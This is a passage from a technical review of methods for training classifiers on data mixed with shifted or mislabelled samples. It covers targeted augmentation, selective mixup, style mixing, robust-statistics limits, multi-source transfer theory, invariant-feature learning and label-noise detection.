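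Targeted augmentation needs someone to name the misleading features, and many methods that blend samples need a domain label for each sample. Others rely instead on a general assumption, such as that a drawing differs from a photograph mainly in colour and texture.

### Too little randomisation and too much

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) studies models that must work in places absent from training, such as wildlife cameras at new locations. It sorts image features by whether they vary between domains (here, cameras) and whether they help predict the label across all possible domains. An animal's shape varies little between cameras and helps identify the species. The direction it faces also varies little but doesn't help. The background varies a lot, and only parts of it are useful. A savanna makes an elephant more likely and a Guatemalan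 forest almost rules one out, but whether there are two trees in view or three should not matter.

The number of trees can still mislead a model trained on photographs from few cameras. If the only camera with three trees in view stands in a savanna, three trees become a sign of savanna and therefore of elephants. Only adding more cameras can break this link, because more photographs from the same cameras show the same trees in the same habitat.

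Gao and colleagues work this out for linear regression. Each domain has hidden traits, some useful ($\mu_{\text{rob}}$) and some misleading, which vary independently between domains with variance $\tau^2$. The model sees only noisy versions of them, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The label is a number that depends on the object and on the useful traits:

$$y=\beta_{\text{obj}}^\top x_{\text{obj}}+\beta_{\text{rob}}^\top\mu_{\text{rob}}+\text{noise}$$

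Write $\gamma^2=\tau^2/\sigma^2$. A model that ignores all domain-dependent features has a higher expected squared error on new domains than the best linear model, by

$$B=\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\,\|\beta_{\text{rob}}\|^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

Now suppose that there are $D$ training domains with unlimited samples from each, and $p$ domain-dependent features in total. Gao and colleagues prove the following about the extra error:

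| Augmentation | What it randomises | Extra error on new domains |
|---|---|---|
| None or generic | Nothing that varies between domains | At least $B(1-D/p)$ when $D<p$ |
| Domain-invariant | Everything that varies between domains | Exactly $B$, however many domains there are |
| Targeted | Only the misleading features | Shrinks about as fast as $(\log D)/D$ once $D$ is large enough |

Their simulations use 5 useful features, 500 misleading ones and $\gamma^2=10$. With 200 training domains, the formulas give an extra error of at least 60% of $B$ for generic augmentation and at most about 6% of $B$ for targeted augmentation. Generic augmentation leaves the trees in the images, so the model still learns from them. Full invariance removes both the trees and the savanna, and adding more cameras cannot restore the savanna.

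Generic augmentation looks useless here partly because the theory assumes unlimited samples, which leaves no variance for it to remove. When Gao and colleagues simulated only 5,000 samples in total, generic augmentation did lower the error, but with fewer than 1,000 domains the error was still well above that of targeted augmentation. Full invariance had a lower error than both generic augmentation and no augmentation when there were few domains, but a higher error than either when there were many.

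### Wildlife cameras, tumour slides and bird calls

Gao and colleagues then designed a targeted augmentation for each of three real datasets and tested each one on domains absent from training. All three designs drew on specialist knowledge, and two also used records about individual samples.

The training images in the wildlife dataset come from 243 cameras. The augmentation cuts out an animal and pastes it only onto backgrounds from cameras that also photographed that species, which roughly preserves the habitat. It requires an outline of each animal and a record of which camera took each picture. Macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and weights all species equally, was 36.5% with this augmentation, 33.3% with the best competing method and 30.2% without augmentation.

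The second task was to decide whether a patch of a tissue slide contains a tumour, with training slides from three hospitals. Stain colour differs between hospitals for technical reasons. Patients' cancer stage also differs between hospitals, but it is relevant to the diagnosis. The augmentation therefore randomly alters the colours of the two standard stains and leaves cell shapes unchanged. Accuracy at a new hospital was 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best competing method.

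For the third dataset, Gao and colleagues assembled bird recordings from nine training microphones. They pasted each call onto another recording from the same region, since background insects indicate habitat, and varied the signal to imitate different microphone settings. To do this, they had to know the time and pitch range of every call and the region of every recording. Their method achieved a macro F1 of 37.8% at new microphones, against 31.8% for the best competing method. Across the datasets, the gains over the best competing method range from 3.2 to 15.2 percentage points.

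The stain augmentation best fits a training set of unrecorded origin, because the program can apply it without knowing which hospital prepared a slide. The other two augmentations have simpler versions that also ignore the source. Pasting animals onto any background gave 34.7%, a gain of 4.5 points over no augmentation, compared with 6.3 for the full version. Pasting bird calls onto recordings from any region gave 33.7%, a gain of 5.9 points, compared with 10.0 for the full version. The simpler versions therefore kept much of the benefit without source records, although someone still had to outline the animals and mark the calls.

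Targeted augmentation adds less to a strong pre-trained network. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, a large network pre-trained on images and their captions. Without augmentation, it reached 96.0% on slides from the new hospital, more than the smaller network reached with stain jitter. Adding the jitter raised this to 97.1%, removing over a quarter of the remaining errors. On the wildlife pictures, the targeted augmentation raised CLIP's score from 43.5% to 45.5%.

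### Blending samples from known sources

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed LISA in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*. LISA is mixup with rules about which samples to blend. One rule pairs samples with the same label from different domains. If most waterbirds in the training set appear on water and most landbirds on land, blending a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land gives an image that is still labeled fully "waterbird" but has an ambiguous background. The other rule pairs samples with different labels from the same domain, so the label changes but the type of background doesn't. Training alternates between the two rules at random, in a proportion the team tunes.

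On the waterbird dataset, LISA raised accuracy in the worst group of bird and background from 63.7% with pooled training to 89.2%, but average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 91.8%. The same tradeoff appeared with faces (worst group from 47.8% to 89.3%, average from 94.9% to 92.4%) and with toxic online comments (worst group from 56.0% to 72.6%, average from 92.2% to 89.2%). Whether it is worthwhile depends on which groups the model will be used on. LISA also improved on pooled training in all five of the paper's tests on unseen domains, by 0.9 to 6.8 points, though the largest gain varied widely between runs.

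Giving more weight to the small groups, without any blending, is much simpler and did nearly as well, raising the worst-group accuracy on waterbirds to 88.0% and keeping the average at 95.1%. This suggests that the choice of pairs may matter more than the blending. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) tested that in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*. They selected pairs by the same rules but put the two samples into the training batch unblended, dropping half of the samples to keep the batch the same size. Any improvement over pooled training then had to come from which samples the network saw.

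Selecting pairs changes the training distribution because the partner must differ from the first sample. Suppose that 77% of samples belong to class A and 23% to class B. If every partner comes from the other class, 23% of the partners belong to A and 77% to B, so each class makes up half of the paired samples. Teney and colleagues prove that with more classes, this rule makes the class proportions more even or leaves them unchanged.

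On waterbirds, this resampling explained the whole benefit of the best pairing rule. On the toxic comments, the best rule worked better without blending. On hospital readmissions and the subject categories of research preprints, blending and resampling each helped. Yearbook portraits gave the clearest evidence that blending itself helps, because pairing within a class still beat pooled training even though it doesn't change the class proportions.

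The resampling helped because the test data in all five datasets were more balanced than the training data. When Teney and colleagues swapped the training and test periods of the yearbook portraits, the methods that had improved accuracy lowered it. Teams therefore need to know, or guess correctly, which way the proportions will shift.

Even proportions are the wrong aim for a team with one fixed target. Pairing every sample with one from the other domain gives the target and shifted groups half the weight each, as long as the blending proportions average one half. This has the same effect on the average as setting $\alpha=1/2$ in the weighted objective. In the threshold example with 100 target samples and $\Delta=\sigma$, the bias becomes $\Delta/2$ whatever the contamination fraction. Same-class blending across domains would lower the target error from 36.91% to 32.95% with 1,000 shifted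 samples, but raise it from 31.25% to 33.01% with 24. Deleting the shifted samples gives an error of 30.94% in both cases, and a team with the domain labels LISA needs could do that instead.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 training methods for text classifiers, including mixup and LISA, when the link between source and label changes after training. For example, a hospital might first contribute notes from selected high-risk patients and later send notes from everyone. Rebalancing the training data to remove the link between source and label remained a strong baseline. This again requires knowing the source of every training sample, and Tan and colleagues call the problem mathematically intractable if the source is entirely hidden and has no observed proxy.

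### Assumptions in place of domain labels

MixStyle, which Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, assumes that an image's style shows up in simple statistics of a network's early layers. Each layer produces a set of maps that record where it detects certain patterns. MixStyle takes the mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ of each map and blends them with those of another image $\tilde x$:

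$$\big[\lambda\sigma(x)+(1-\lambda)\sigma(\tilde x)\big]\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\lambda\mu(x)+(1-\lambda)\mu(\tilde x)$$

The spatial pattern still comes from $x$, and so does the object. In effect, a photo of a dog takes on some of the style of a sketch and keeps its label.

Zhou and colleagues trained on three of the four PACS styles and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy was 79.5% without MixStyle, 82.8% when they paired images at random, and 83.7% when they used domain labels to pair images of different styles, so the labels added only 0.9 points. Ordinary mixup gave 78.5%, slightly worse than training without either method. The results from different layers support the assumption behind MixStyle. It worked best in the first three blocks of the network, and adding it to the fourth and last block cut accuracy to 75.6%, because that block's statistics reflect the class as well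 as the style.

A similar idea in network security uses knowledge about signals. *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (Yan, Lang and Li, 2026) found that public datasets contain accidental signs of how the data were collected. In one dataset, harmless and malicious traffic carried different link-layer tags only because of the capture method. A published detector used this tag, along with timing and another connection setting. Its F1 score fell from 94.89% to below 50% when the researchers altered or removed these features.

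Yan and colleagues' remedy builds on an existing method that keeps the slow trend in a sequence of packets and replaces the fast fluctuations with those from another sequence. The assumption is that the trend reflects what the traffic is doing while the fluctuations depend more on the network. In a preliminary experiment, models trained only on the trends did about as well on shifted traffic as models trained on everything, and always better than models trained only on the fluctuations. They report that their full method outperformed other augmentations on several datasets. The method could also randomise source-specific details in unmarked data, provided the source doesn't change the trend as well.

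*AugMix* (2019) relies on a weaker assumption, that a set of simple image operations leaves the label intact. It applies several random chains of these operations to an image and blends the results, which varies the image without degrading it as badly as one long chain would. An additional loss penalises the network when its predictions differ between versions of the same image. Lyle and colleagues pointed out that averaging over transformed copies does not require this consistency, so *AugMix* should make a network ignore the chosen distortions more reliably. It can merge two sources only if those distortions resemble the difference between the sources.

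The assumption behind UMIX, which Han, Liang and colleagues (2022) proposed in *UMIX*, is riskier for contaminated data. The method first trains an ordinary network and records how often it mislabels each training sample in the later passes. If $u_i$ is that frequency, the sample gets the weight

$$w_i=\eta u_i+1$$

in a second round of training with mixup, where $\eta$ is a setting that the team chooses. Mixup keeps producing new images, which should stop the weights from losing their effect as the network comes to fit all its data. Han and colleagues report that UMIX consistently outperformed earlier methods that don't use group labels.

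UMIX gives more weight to samples that the network often gets wrong, on the assumption that they belong to a rare group on which the model must also do well. Han and colleagues assume that the training data contain no noisy samples, because they consider it usually intractable to tell those from rare ones. If a few ships are labeled "bird", the network will probably get them wrong often, so their weight will rise. Suppose that 5% of samples are shifted, that the network misclassifies them 60% of the time and the others 10% of the time, and that $\eta=10$. The shifted samples then get a weight of 7 and the others 2, so the shifted share of the total weight rises from 5% to about 16%. If the shifted samples outnumber the target ones, the network may instead struggle with the target samples, and giving more weight to its mistakes could help.

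### When one of the two blended samples is shifted

Random blending spreads the shifted samples over more training images but doesn't reduce their average share, so blending within each class leaves the threshold example as biased as before.

Blending also fails to correct labels that follow a different rule. Mixing 60% of a cat photograph with 40% of a ship photograph labelled "bird" produces a label that is 40% "bird" for an image that contains no bird. If the same ship is mixed with a real bird, the label is entirely "bird" although part of the image is a ship. MixStyle gives the ship the colours of another photograph, but the picture still shows a ship labelled "bird".

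Blending styles is more promising when the shifted samples are correctly labelled sketches, because it moves them towards the photographs. But it also moves some photographs towards the sketches. By default, MixStyle acts on half of the images and moves each one, on average, halfway to the style of its partner. With random pairing, one MixStyle layer reduces the average difference in style between the two groups by a quarter, whatever their sizes, and the network can still distinguish most sketches from photographs.

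Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, argue that blending images improves robustness only indirectly and can teach a network the artefacts of the blending process. Their method tracks which pixels came from which image. When it pastes part of image B into image A, it penalises the network if B's pixels influence the score for A's label, or the reverse. Tracking the pixels doesn't reveal whether either original was shifted. If a ship were labelled "bird", the penalty would tie that label more firmly to the ship.

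| Method | What someone must know | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stain jitter | That stain colour misleads | Slides from a new hospital | 90.5% accuracy; best competitor 75.3% |
| Pasting animals | Animal outlines; camera of each image | New wildlife cameras | 36.5% macro F1; best competitor 33.3% |
| Pasting bird calls | Position of each call; region of each recording | New microphones | 37.8% macro F1; best competitor 31.8% |
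| LISA | Usually the domain of each sample | Worst group of waterbirds | 89.2% accuracy; pooled training 63.7% |
| MixStyle, random pairs | That early-layer statistics capture the shift | Unseen PACS styles | 82.8% accuracy; 79.5% without it |
| Frequency mixing | That slow trends are reliable | Shifted network traffic | Better detection than other augmentations |
| AugMix | That the chosen operations preserve labels | Robustness to image corruption | Improved robustness |
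| UMIX | That frequent mistakes indicate rare groups | Groups that are rare in training | Better than earlier methods without group labels |

### From unseen domains to a contaminated target

Most of these tests measure a model's performance in a domain absent from its training data, or on the group where it does worst. A team with a contaminated training set instead needs the model to do well on a target that is already in the data, and success elsewhere doesn't count.

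Some features that mislead across many domains are useful within a single one. If the target is one wildlife camera, the position of its trees may indicate where a certain species tends to appear, and randomising the background would remove that information. A team should therefore call a feature misleading only if its relation to the label differs between the shifted samples and the target.

Results on fresh samples from the training domains are closer to what such a team needs, but they are mixed. Gao and colleagues found that targeted augmentation raised macro F1 from 46.5% to 50.2% on the training cameras and from 70.0% to 75.6% on the training microphones. It left CLIP's accuracy on slides from the training hospitals almost unchanged, at 99.4% instead of 99.5%. For the research preprints, however, Teney and colleagues found that blending selected pairs gave better results than leaving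 them unblended when the test papers came from a later period, but much worse results when they came from the training period.

Even these scores don't measure how much harm the augmentation removed. Measuring that would also require models trained on the target alone, but Gao and colleagues' comparisons on real data use all the training domains together.

Stain jitter is the most likely to pass such a test. It requires no record of where a slide came from, it acts on a difference that pathologists understand, and it leaves the cells unchanged. If laboratories differ only in stain colour, a wide enough jitter makes their slides nearly interchangeable. If they also use different scanners or disagree about what counts as a tumour, those differences remain after the jitter, and the shifted slides can still bias the model.

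## Can any method succeed with no knowledge of where the samples came from?

Stain jitter works without a record of each slide's origin, but its designers still know how laboratories differ. Suppose a team lacks even that knowledge and has only labelled samples from two distributions, with no hint about which samples belong together, how the two groups differ, or which group is the target. There is a limit to what any training method can do for such a team. The short argument for this limit was worked out here, not taken from the literature.

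### The exchange argument

Call the two distributions $P$ and $Q$, and suppose that half of the samples come from each. One team wants a model for $P$. Another team has exactly the same files but wants a model for $Q$. A procedure that uses only the files gives both teams the same classifier $h$, so their average error is

$$\tfrac12\big[e_P(h)+e_Q(h)\big]\;\ge\;\tfrac12\min_{h'}\big[e_P(h')+e_Q(h')\big]$$

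The minimum on the right is the quantity $\lambda$ from Ben-David and colleagues' bound, so at least one of the teams has an error of $\lambda/2$ or more. This holds even if the procedure includes augmentation, automatic cleaning, or tuning on held-out files, because these steps are the same for both teams.

In the threshold example with $\mu/\sigma=0.5$ and $\Delta/\sigma=1$, the best compromise is a threshold halfway between the two ideal ones, which gives each team an error of 32.9%. A team that knows its target can reach 30.9%. Neither more data nor a more flexible classifier will close this gap. In the mixture, inputs above the halfway point are more often in class 1 and inputs below it are more often in class 0, so no other rule has a lower average error.

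Pooled training on 100 samples from each distribution already has an error of 32.96%, within 0.03 percentage points of the limit. Any method that does clearly better for one team must do worse for the other. For example, reflection about 0 has an error of 30.9% for the team whose target is centred at 0, but 37.9% for the other team.

The teams lose more when their targets conflict more. With $\Delta=0.16\sigma$, the limit is only about 0.06 percentage points above the error of a team that knows its target. If $Q$ contains the same inputs as $P$ with opposite labels, every classifier averages 50% error.

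The even split matters only because it stops a team from using group size to identify its target. A team that cannot assume its target is the larger group faces the same limit at any contamination fraction.

A trusted sample breaks the symmetry, because the two teams would have different ones. If a team knows what $P$ and $Q$ look like but not which is its target, 16 trusted labelled samples are enough to choose correctly about 98% of the time when $\Delta=\sigma$. When $\Delta=0.16\sigma$, it needs about 625 for the same accuracy, although a wrong choice then does much less harm.

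### What a majority of target samples makes possible

Statisticians have long studied the case in which most of the data are good. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) traces the standard model to Peter Huber's early papers on robust estimation. Each sample comes from a target distribution $P_\theta$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from some other distribution $Q$ with probability $\varepsilon$:

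$$(1-\varepsilon)P_\theta+\varepsilon Q$$

The team knows the general form of the target distribution, such as a bell curve, but not its parameter $\theta$. It knows nothing about $Q$. It must also know that $\varepsilon$ is below one half to get a useful guarantee.

The threshold example with unlimited data and 10% contamination shows how an unshifted majority helps. If the shifted samples lie $10\sigma$ too high, the class means move by $\sigma$, and the target error rises to 37.9%. A threshold halfway between the class medians moves by only $0.14\sigma$, which keeps the error at 31.0%. Moving a few samples farther away can shift a mean without limit but barely affects a median.

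The median's advantage almost disappears when the shift is moderate. With $\Delta=\sigma$, the mean-based threshold moves by $0.10\sigma$ and the median-based one by $0.09\sigma$. The median protects against gross outliers much better than against shifted samples that overlap with the target. On clean, normally distributed data, its variance is also about 57% higher than the mean's in large samples.

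Some error remains even with the best robust method. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) explains why in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If two possible targets $P_1$ and $P_2$ are within $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ of each other, some pair of contaminating distributions makes the mixtures identical:

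$$(1-\varepsilon)P_1+\varepsilon Q_1=(1-\varepsilon)P_2+\varepsilon Q_2$$

The contamination supplies whatever one target lacks compared with the other. This is another exchange argument, but this time the team knows that most samples come from its target and doesn't know what the rest look like.

For a normal distribution and $\varepsilon=10\%$, contamination can make two means that are $0.28\sigma$ apart indistinguishable. Any estimate must then be off by at least $0.14\sigma$ in one of the two cases, however much data the team collects. The median's worst error with unlimited data is also $0.14\sigma$, so no estimator can guarantee a smaller worst-case bias. As $\varepsilon$ approaches one half, the permitted distance between the two distributions approaches 1, its maximum, and the guarantee disappears.

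For the mean of a $p$-dimensional normal distribution, the smallest squared error that any method can guarantee is at least of the order of

$$\max\left(\frac pn,\;\varepsilon^2\right)$$

Ignoring constants, further samples stop helping at about $n=p/\varepsilon^2$. With 10% contamination, that is 100 samples for one dimension and 100,000 for a thousand dimensions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes the same two parts in more general problems. One is the error with clean data, and the other depends on how much the quantity of interest can differ between distributions that contamination can make indistinguishable.

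The second part can matter even at low contamination. *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* (2017) finds a level below which contamination does not change how fast the error falls as samples are added. For a density with smoothness 1, this level is proportional to $n^{-2/3}$. If the constant were 1, the level would be 1% for a thousand samples and 0.01% for a million, so a larger dataset has to be cleaner to benefit fully from its size.

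In Huber's model the number of outliers is random, but a real training set contains a fixed number. According to *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019), limits proved for the random version also imply limits when the number of outliers has a fixed maximum.

Huber's assumptions may hold well for a curated dataset with a small share of strange images, but not for one dominated by shifted samples. A team can't tell from the unmarked files which kind it has. It would have to know that most samples come from the target distribution, which is already knowledge of where the samples came from.

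### Datasets with and without a ranking

Many teams know which samples came from the same source, such as a hospital or website, even if nobody knows which sources resemble the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, analyse this case with $N$ source datasets of $n$ samples each and possibly some target samples. They assume that one classifier is best for every source and for the target. Under this favourable assumption, no source conflicts with the target, but some are much less informative about it than others.

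They measure closeness by a transfer exponent $\rho$. Let $\mathcal E(h)$ be the excess error of a classifier, meaning its error minus that of the best classifier available. A source has exponent $\rho$ if, for some constant $C$ and every classifier $h$,

$$\mathcal E_{\text{target}}(h)\le C\,\mathcal E_{\text{source}}(h)^{1/\rho}$$

Ignoring $C$, an excess error of 1% on the source limits the excess error on the target to 1% if $\rho=1$, but only to 10% if $\rho=2$. In effect, $n$ source samples are about as useful as $n^{1/\rho}$ target samples, so if $\rho=2$, 10,000 source samples are about as useful as 100 target samples.

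A second number, $\beta$, describes label noise. With $m$ target samples, the best achievable excess error is of order $m^{-1/(2-\beta)}$, which ranges from $1/\sqrt m$ at $\beta=0$ to $1/m$ at $\beta=1$.

Now suppose that someone ranks the datasets by closeness to the target. The team needs to consider only the nearest dataset, the nearest two and so on, instead of every possible combination. For each of these pools, Hanneke and Kpotufe's procedure lists the classifiers that do not perform clearly worse than the best one on that pool. It then returns a classifier that appears on every list. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its excess error is at most

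$$\min_t\left(n_{(1)}+\dots+n_{(t)}\right)^{-1/((2-\beta)\bar\rho_t)}$$

Here $n_{(1)},\dots,n_{(t)}$ are the sizes of the $t$ nearest datasets, including the target's own, and $\bar\rho_t$ is their average exponent, weighted by size. Apart from those factors, this is the best possible guarantee when every exponent is at least 1, and the procedure achieves it without knowing $\beta$ or any exponent.

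An approximate ranking can be enough. Swapping two datasets that are about equally close to the target does little harm, and mistakes matter mainly when they move a dataset across the best cut-off. If a distribution drifts gradually, we can rank samples by date, treating the newest as nearest to the present target. Each sample can then count as its own dataset.

The guarantee no longer holds without a ranking. For $\beta<1$ and $n<2/\beta-1$, Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that with enough source datasets, no procedure without the ranking can guarantee an excess error lower than a constant multiple of $n_D^{-1/(2-\beta)}$, where $n_D$ is the number of target samples. With no target samples, the guaranteed error doesn't shrink. A procedure that receives the ranking can make the excess error as small as desired.

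The proof uses an input whose correct label is in doubt. A few good sources always show this input with the correct label. Many noisy sources show it rarely, with labels that are right only slightly more than half the time. Occasionally, a noisy source happens to contain only this input, always with the wrong label, so it looks just like a good source for the opposite answer. With enough noisy sources, these misleading sources can outnumber the good ones.

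The theorem covers $n=1$, where every sample is its own dataset and the grouping adds no information. A team with only unmarked files is in this situation. But the proof applies only when there are very many noisy samples. For $\beta=0.5$, $n=1$ and 16 good samples, it requires about 24 billion noisy ones, even if an unspecified constant in the condition is only 1. The difficulty may well begin with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

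The theorem also doesn't apply in several favourable cases. When $\beta=1$, which includes the case where the best classifier predicts every label correctly, ordinary pooled training is nearly optimal. Pooling also works well if a fixed share of all the samples comes from nearby sources. That share can be a minority because Hanneke and Kpotufe assume that even distant sources have the same best classifier. Ships labelled "bird" would violate this assumption.

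Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, proved an impossibility result that holds for any number of samples per dataset, $n$, but needs at least $n^{n\beta/(1-\beta)}$ datasets. For $\beta=0.5$ and 10 samples in each, that is 10 billion datasets. A dozen hospitals with 1,500 patients each are far too few for the result to apply. It remains open whether the result holds when the number of datasets grows only polynomially with $n$.

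Hanneke and Xu also give an example that shows how much it can help to know which samples came from the same source. In one version, one source labels an input correctly 75% of the time, 999 others label it at random with even odds, and each supplies 1,000 samples. The good source is easy to identify because about 750 of its labels agree, while the others have about 500 of each label, with a standard deviation of about 16. If the samples are pooled without a record of their sources, the expected number of correct labels is only 250 more than half of the million, with a standard deviation of 500, so a majority vote is right only about 69% of the time.

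### Two sources can be enough

In a different problem, not knowing which source is closer can be costly with only two of them. Chakraborty and Maity (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, study the estimation of a parameter with $d$ components. The team has $n_0$ target samples and $n$ samples from each source. They compare its squared error with that of a method that knows upper limits on each source's distance from the target. For a fixed number of sources, two or more, the unavoidable worst-case ratio is of the order of

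$$\max\left(1,\frac{n}{d\,n_0}\right)$$

Their proof also swaps the roles of the sources. Suppose one source has mean 0, the other has mean 0.05, and the target matches one of them. With a standard deviation of 1, 100 target samples give a standard error of 0.1, which is too coarse to tell which source matches. If each source has 10,000 samples, a team that knows which one matches can estimate the target's mean to within about 0.01. Without that knowledge, its typical error is at least about 0.024, averaged over the two cases.

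With a single source, a data-driven method can match the informed method up to logarithmic factors, because it only has to decide whether to use that source. With several sources, the penalty stays bounded as long as $n$ is at most of the order of $d\,n_0$. For larger $n$, Chakraborty and Maity can reduce the penalty if the order of the sources is known, if the sources form a few clusters, or if the harmful ones lie far enough from the target for a simple test to detect them. The last condition resembles gross outliers in Huber's model, where the samples that look most dangerous are the easiest to handle.

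### Finding stable features without environment labels

Some researchers want a model to rely only on features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) call these features invariant and the others spurious. They ask whether a program can separate the two when nobody has recorded which environment each training sample came from.

Their counterexample has two features, which we can take to be the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. Each feature votes for one of two equally common labels. In the mixed data, the votes are correct this often:

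| Shape's vote | Colour's vote | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 63.75% |
| Correct | Wrong | 11.25% |
| Wrong | Correct | 21.25% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.75% |

Overall, shape is correct 75% of the time and colour 85%. Two different pairs of equal-sized environments could have produced this table. In the first pair, shape is correct 75% of the time in both environments, while colour is correct 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second pair, colour is correct 85% of the time in both environments, while shape is correct 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Mixing either pair gives identical data, even though the stable feature is shape in the first pair and colour in the second.

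Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the invariant features are the direct causes of the label and that a learner sees only inputs and labels. For any such mixed distribution, another causal history with different invariant features can produce the same data.

They also built an image dataset for each history and tested on a new environment where the spurious feature predicted the label correctly only 10% of the time. A method that guesses the environments reached 67.2% accuracy when shape was the stable feature but 17.8% when colour was. Ordinary training reached 14.5% when shape was stable and 80.1% when colour was. Invariant risk minimisation, which received the true environment labels, reached 66.4% and 84.7% respectively.

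Extra information about each sample can replace those labels. In the digit example, suppose the first environment's pictures were taken in the morning and the second's in the afternoon. Splitting the data by time would show which feature's accuracy changes. Lin and colleagues' method searches for splits that make a model's features look as unstable as possible, while training the model to avoid unstable features.

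They prove, under some technical assumptions, that this works if the extra information $Z$ meets two conditions. Once the invariant features are known, $Z$ must add no information about the label. And for every spurious feature, there must be a way to split the data using $Z$ so that the feature's relation to the label differs between groups. Times, places and photo metadata can qualify, but a direct cause or effect of the label cannot. Splits based on the labels also fail, because they can make even an invariant feature's relation to the label seem to vary between groups.

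More of this information helped in an experiment on recognising smiles, where gender was the misleading feature. Without gender labels, ordinary training was 47.6% accurate in the worst test environment. Lin and colleagues' method also reached 47.6% with one other attribute, such as whether a person looked young, but it reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation reached 75.0% with environments based on gender.

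An unstable feature, such as the trees in view of a single wildlife camera, can still be useful if the training data already includes the target environment. In the digit example, colour is the better guide in both environments under both histories, so a team that wants a model for either environment doesn't need to know which history is true. Avoiding unstable features can lower accuracy on the original distribution. When Lin and colleagues classified land cover from satellite data, using location as the extra information raised accuracy in Africa, which was absent from the training data, from 58.3% to 66.1%, but lowered accuracy on new samples from the training regions from 75.9% to 72.2%.

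## Can the shifted samples be found during training?

The limits on learning from unmarked files don't rule out detecting the shifted samples when they are a minority and behave differently from the rest. For example, a network may learn them more slowly or predict labels other than the ones they were given. De Silva and colleagues call finding them statistically challenging and did not attempt it. Many others have tried, but mostly to find wrong labels, and such methods may miss a correctly labelled sketch or a ship that is consistently labelled "bird".

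### Identical records from different sources

Suppose a hospital wants to predict an illness from blood pressure. In its own records, 60 ill patients and 20 healthy ones have a reading of 150. A second clinic, whose device reads too high, adds 20 healthy patients with the same reading. The 40 healthy records at 150 are now identical, although 20 are rare but valid and 20 are shifted.

Any score computed from only the reading and the label is the same for all of those 40 records. A model fitted to the mixture gives a 60% probability of illness at 150. Its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the recorded label, is 0.92 for the healthy patients and 0.51 for the ill ones. A filter that removes high-loss records would therefore remove all 40 healthy patients, half of them wrongly.

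If the second clinic had added 80 healthy patients instead, healthy patients would outnumber ill ones 100 to 60. The ill patients would then have the higher loss, and the filter would flag 60 valid target records and no shifted ones.

For training, the hospital only needs to delete the right number of the identical records. Deleting any 20 of the 40, or any 80 of the 100, restores the right proportions. But the hospital can't work out that number from the mixed records.

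### Four signals

High loss early in training can reveal wrongly labelled images, because networks tend to learn them more slowly than correctly labelled ones. *Is your noise correction noisy?* (2022) describes how the losses often form two humps. After a few passes through the data, fitting a mixture of two distributions to the losses gives the probability that each sample belongs to the low-loss hump. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side and each selects low-loss samples for the other. DivideMix also uses two networks, but it keeps the high-loss images and replaces their labels with the networks' own guesses.

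Looking for samples with high loss works best when the errors are scattered. A few birds labelled "cat" at random have little in common that a network could learn quickly. But if every ship is labelled "bird", the network can learn that rule as easily as it learns to recognise birds. De Silva and colleagues' largest mixtures have 2,000 ships and trucks to 100 birds and cats, so the images with high loss would probably be the birds and cats.

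A sample's loss depends on when it is measured, so other methods track each sample throughout training. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counted how often a network "forgot" a sample, meaning that it labelled the sample correctly and then got it wrong the next time. Networks forgot mislabelled samples more often, but they also forgot unusual ones.

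Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, propose a score that averages the predicted probabilities over all passes. If $\bar p_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ and $y$ is the recorded label, the score is

$$S=\max_{k\neq y}\ln\bar p_k-\ln\bar p_y$$

A picture labelled "bird" with average probabilities of 0.2 for "bird" and 0.7 for "cat" has a score of 1.25. A positive score means that the network gave another class a higher average probability than the labelled one.

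**Disagreement with cross-validated predictions.** Confident learning usually splits the data into several parts and predicts the labels in each part with a network trained on the others, so that the network cannot have memorised the labels it is checking. The threshold for each class is the average predicted probability of that class among the samples labelled with it. If the threshold is 0.8 for "bird" and 0.6 for "cat", a picture labelled "bird" with a probability of 0.65 for "cat" counts as a likely cat. Counting these mismatches gives an estimate of how many labels of each class are wrong. One version of the method then removes that many samples from each class, starting with those whose labels have the lowest predicted probability.

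Setting a separate threshold for each class stops the method from flagging every member of a hard class. It doesn't help with ships consistently labelled "bird", because the networks that check them have trained on other ships with the same label.

**Outlier filters** look for samples in unusual positions rather than samples with unlikely labels. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) describes TopoFilter, which assumes that clean samples form dense clusters in a network's internal representation. TopoFilter alternates between selecting those clusters and retraining the network on them.

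*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies robust statistics to the samples' gradients, which describe how each sample would change the model's parameters. It fits a model, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the samples whose gradients lie farthest out along it, and repeats. On a spam dataset with 1% of the data deliberately corrupted, its test error was 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other defences and 3% without corruption.

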